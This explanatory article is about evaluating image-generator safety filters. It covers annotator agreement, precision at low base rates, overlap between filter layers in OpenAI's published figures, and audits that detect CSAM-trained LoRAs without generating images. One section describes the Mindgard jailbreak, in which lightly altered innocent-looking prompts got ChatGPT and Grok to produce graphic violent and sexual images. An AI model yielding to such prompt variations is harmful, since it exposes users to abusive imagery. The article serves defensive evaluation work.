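To calculate kappa, researchers first find how often pairs of annotators gave an image the same label. If n people label image i, and n_ij of them choose label j, the agreement on that image is

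$$P_i = \frac{\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If two of three people choose "explicit" and the third chooses "borderline", only one of the three pairs agrees, so P_i is 1/3. The observed agreement P is the average of P_i over all images. Chance agreement Pₑ is the sum of the labels' squared shares.

Suppose the annotators used the three labels for 60%, 20% and 20% of their answers. Then Pₑ is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04, or 0.44. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

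$$P = P_e + \kappa\,(1-P_e)$$

Two annotators who guessed with the same shares of labels would agree on 44% of images. A kappa of 0.24 therefore means they agree on 57%, and a kappa of 0.57 means they agree on 76%. For hate, the annotators did only modestly better than guessing.

Taking a majority vote helps less than one might expect. Imagine an image that 60% of all possible annotators would call explicit. A panel of three would reach that verdict with probability

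$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

So a judge that always gave the majority view of the whole population would still be marked wrong on about 35% of such images.

Gemini's precision on DALL-E 3 images was 47% for hate and 48% for self-harm, compared with 67% for nudity. Some of that gap probably reflects uncertain labels, as Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge. The samples were also small. The self-harm set had only 19 explicit images, so Gemini's measured recall of 63% is compatible with a true value from about 41% to 81%. For hate and suicide on the newer generators, one person labelled 60 images per set, so agreement between labellers can't be measured. None of those images had scored below 0.5, so the recall figures leave out any unsafe images that Gemini missed badly.

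The annotators belonged to the research team and had almost no written guidance, while Gemini had detailed criteria. A policy with worked examples would probably help annotators agree more often. Researchers could also report results separately for images that all annotators agreed on, which would show how much of a judge's apparent error comes from disputed cases.

### From a test to a working service

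Violations are far rarer on a real service than in the DALL-E 3 set, where they made up 28% of the images. Suppose that 0.1% of a million images violate the policy, and that a classifier has a recall of 70% and flags 1% of safe images. It catches 700 of the 1,000 violations and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 safe images, so its precision is

$$\frac{700}{700 + 9{,}990} \approx 0.065$$

Only about 6.5% of the detector's flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.07%.

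Running a second, slower check on the flagged images is an easier way to raise precision. If the check kept 90% of the true violations and 5% of the false alarms, it would leave 630 correct flags and about 500 wrong ones, for a precision of 56%, but recall would drop to 63%.

The 300 violations that the classifier missed are harder to count because they are mixed in with 989,310 images that passed. A random sample of 10,000 of those images would contain about 3 violations. If reviewers found exactly 3, the true number of missed violations could plausibly be between about 60 and 870, and the classifier's recall between 45% and 92%.

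A service can get a better estimate from the same amount of work by sampling more images with scores just below the threshold. It must then weight each image to correct for the uneven sampling. White Circle's main nudity set contained extra images with high Gemini scores, so Gemini's unweighted precision and recall may differ from those on a random sample.

### Do several checks miss the same images?

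Companies usually combine several checks and hope that each will catch what the others miss. If A, B and C stand for a miss by each of three layers, the share of violations that gets through is

$$P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A, B)$$

If each of the three layers misses 10% of unsafe images and the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, get through all three. If all three miss the same images, 10% get through, just as with a single layer. A company that knows only the separate miss rates can't tell which case applies.

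OpenAI published enough detail about ChatGPT Images 2.0 to check this for two layers. The last column multiplies the two separate miss rates.

| Mode | Image check missed | Prompt check missed | Both missed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.7% | 22.8% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Thinking | 23.1% | 52.2% | 12.5% | 12.0% |

The two layers' misses were close to independent. Both layers missed 27 images in the ordinary mode, compared with about 20 expected under independence, and 58 in the thinking mode, compared with about 56. This makes sense, because one layer checks the words of the request and the other checks the finished picture.

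OpenAI's count of violations came from an automated grader. It took the consensus of ten judgments on each image, which reduces random errors but doesn't correct a mistake the grader makes every time. Suppose the grader missed 5% of all violations and OpenAI's filters missed every one of those too. That would add 36 images to the 685 violations OpenAI counted in the ordinary mode and raise the share getting through from 3.9% to 8.7%. This risk is greatest for implied harm, where two models are most likely to miss the same images. To find out how many violations the grader missed, people would have to label a sample of the images it called safe.

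In September, OpenAI broke down the results for its next model, Images 2.5, by type of content. The table covers the version called Sunburst. The first column is reported by OpenAI. The second is calculated from OpenAI's figures and gives the share of unsafe results that were shown rather than blocked.

| Category | Unsafe images shown, per adversarial prompt | Unsafe images shown, per unsafe result |
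|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 2.9% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 4.8% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 6.2% |
| Wrongdoing | 2.86% | 22% |
| All categories | 1.09% | 4.7% |

Hate looks safer than sexual content by the first measure because the model rarely produced hateful images, whereas about 90% of the sexual prompts led to an unsafe result that the filters then had to block. By the second measure, the filters were much worse at stopping hateful images than sexual ones.

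Wrongdoing stands out, with about one in five unsafe results (about 7 of 32) reaching the user. The count is small, but Images 2.0 had a similar rate (about 6 of 30). A picture that helps someone commit a crime may show nothing shocking, so this fits the general weakness in detecting harm that a viewer has to infer. The figures in the second column would be too low if OpenAI's blocked results included requests that would have produced a safe picture.

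OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may contain errors and that the findings apply to a fixed set of prompts. It has since released a newer model, Images 2.6.

Google publishes model cards for its image generators too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) says that such cards provide essential information on "mitigation approaches, and safety performance". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, the web version of the card for Nano Banana 2, describes the safety testing in general terms, as a range of evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) that helped improve the model. To repeat the layering calculation for a Google model, an outsider would need the number of violations each filter caught and the number both caught.

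Outside tests can fill some of this gap. White Circle found that 3.3% of its prompts produced nudity on GPT-Image-2 when each prompt was allowed three tries, so the rate per request was between 1.1% and 3.3%. That is compatible with the 2.07% that OpenAI found for sexual content on Images 2.0, a model of the same generation. The two tests also used different prompts, and an attack that adapts to the filters should get more images through than a fixed list.

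### The Mindgard case

A fixed list of prompts can't include tricks that nobody has thought of yet. In June 2026, the British AI security company Mindgard told the BBC that ChatGPT would produce graphic violence and sexualised images in response to a simple prompt. According to the BBC's report, republished by MyJoyOnline, the researchers had slightly altered a widely shared prompt for making funny pictures. *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (The News International, 2026) quotes a description of the changes as "small and innocent-looking instructions".

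When a request looks this innocent, protection depends on the check of the finished image. In OpenAI's April test of the ordinary mode, that check alone missed 12.7% of violations, compared with 3.9% for the two layers together. The miss rate for some types of prompt can therefore be several times higher than the 3.9% average.

The images contained explicit harm, which is generally easier for classifiers to detect than implied harm, so the prompt filter alone can't explain the failure. The news reports don't include how many attempts Mindgard made or how many failed, so the case shows that a gap existed but not how often an ordinary user would have encountered it.

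OpenAI responded, "After investigating this trend, we've introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt." By 19 June, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026), the researchers said that prompts with small wording changes still worked. A company that blocks one version of a prompt should test many variations before treating the problem as solved, and should keep some of those variations from the people who build the fix.

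Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that in July, Mindgard found that the prompt that had worked on OpenAI's system also worked on Grok, although it never explicitly asked for sexual or violent images. Two companies' filters can evidently share a weakness, which is a reason to test a second company's classifier before counting it as an independent layer.

### Testing for images that nobody may generate

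Every method so far requires someone to make unsafe images and count them. Making child sexual abuse material is a crime in the United States and many other countries, whatever the tester's purpose. Researchers can test a filter on a harmless stand-in, such as pictures of cats and dogs, but this doesn't show whether a particular model can generate the illegal material.

The problem is most pressing for websites that host open-weight models. Their users share LoRAs, small files that adapt an image generator to a new subject or style. CivitAI, one of the largest of these sites, reports that people train hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs in a single month. Uploaders' descriptions are an unreliable way to find illegal ones, because someone who builds an illegal tool is unlikely to label it as one.

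Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, developed a way to inspect a LoRA without making any pictures. The team came from MIT, Boston University and the child-safety organisation Thorn. Their method, Gaussian probing, works in four steps:

1. Add the LoRA to the original generator.
2. Feed the combined model grids of random noise, with no prompt, and let it begin its usual calculations.
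3. Record the activity in a middle layer at each step, and never decode the result into a picture.
4. Average these recordings and give them to a classifier trained on LoRAs whose purpose is already known.

For a LoRA Δ, m grids of noise ν_j and T steps, the average is

$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$$

where H^(t) is the recorded activity at step t. A LoRA makes a fairly small change to the generator's weights, and small changes in weights shift the internal activity in a roughly linear way. If harmful LoRAs shift it in a different direction from harmless ones, a simple classifier can separate them.

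Gaussian probing measures a LoRA's effect on the generator. Classifying the numbers stored in the LoRA's file would be easier, but those numbers can vary without any change in what the LoRA does. A LoRA stores each update as two matrices that the program multiplies together, so someone could multiply one by 10 and divide the other by 10 and get the same product. This rescaling should not affect Gaussian probing.

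The researchers first tested the method on legal material. For each of three generators, with 860 million to 12 billion parameters, they compared LoRAs trained on adult content with LoRAs trained on ordinary pictures, 1,000 of each kind. They varied the training settings at random so that the classifier couldn't rely on them, and they tested it on datasets it hadn't seen in training. On some generators, a simpler method based on the raw weights scored higher. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute this to the simpler method recognizing particular datasets instead of the type of content, which would make it less reliable on new datasets.

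The researchers then tested the method on illegal LoRAs, which they accessed lawfully through authorised organisations. According to a press release, WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, the method identified them with 100% accuracy. The strength of this result depends on how many LoRAs they tested. With 100 illegal LoRAs and no misses, for example, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. False alarms also matter, because if a site received 300,000 LoRAs a month and the method wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, reviewers would have to clear about 300 innocent files.

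This kind of audit has an advantage over judging pictures because the correct answer doesn't depend on annotators' opinions. The label records whether someone trained the LoRA directly on illegal material. That is a narrower question than whether a model can produce such material, which is what the press release says the test checks. A user might combine two LoRAs that each pass, or merge several models, but Suriyakumar and colleagues exclude both cases. The original generator might also be able to produce such material before anyone adapts it.

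*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes an audit that needs less computation and doesn't run the generator. For each layer that a LoRA changes, the audit calculates the leading singular vector, roughly the direction in which the update can change that layer's output the most. It then joins these vectors into one list that represents the LoRA. The paper reports that this list can be used to identify the subject a LoRA was trained on, across several datasets and original models. This is encouraging, but Suriyakumar and colleagues' results with raw weights are a reason to test the method on LoRAs from sources not used to develop it. A website could run this audit on every upload and Gaussian probing on the doubtful ones, provided that it first measured how often the two miss the same files.
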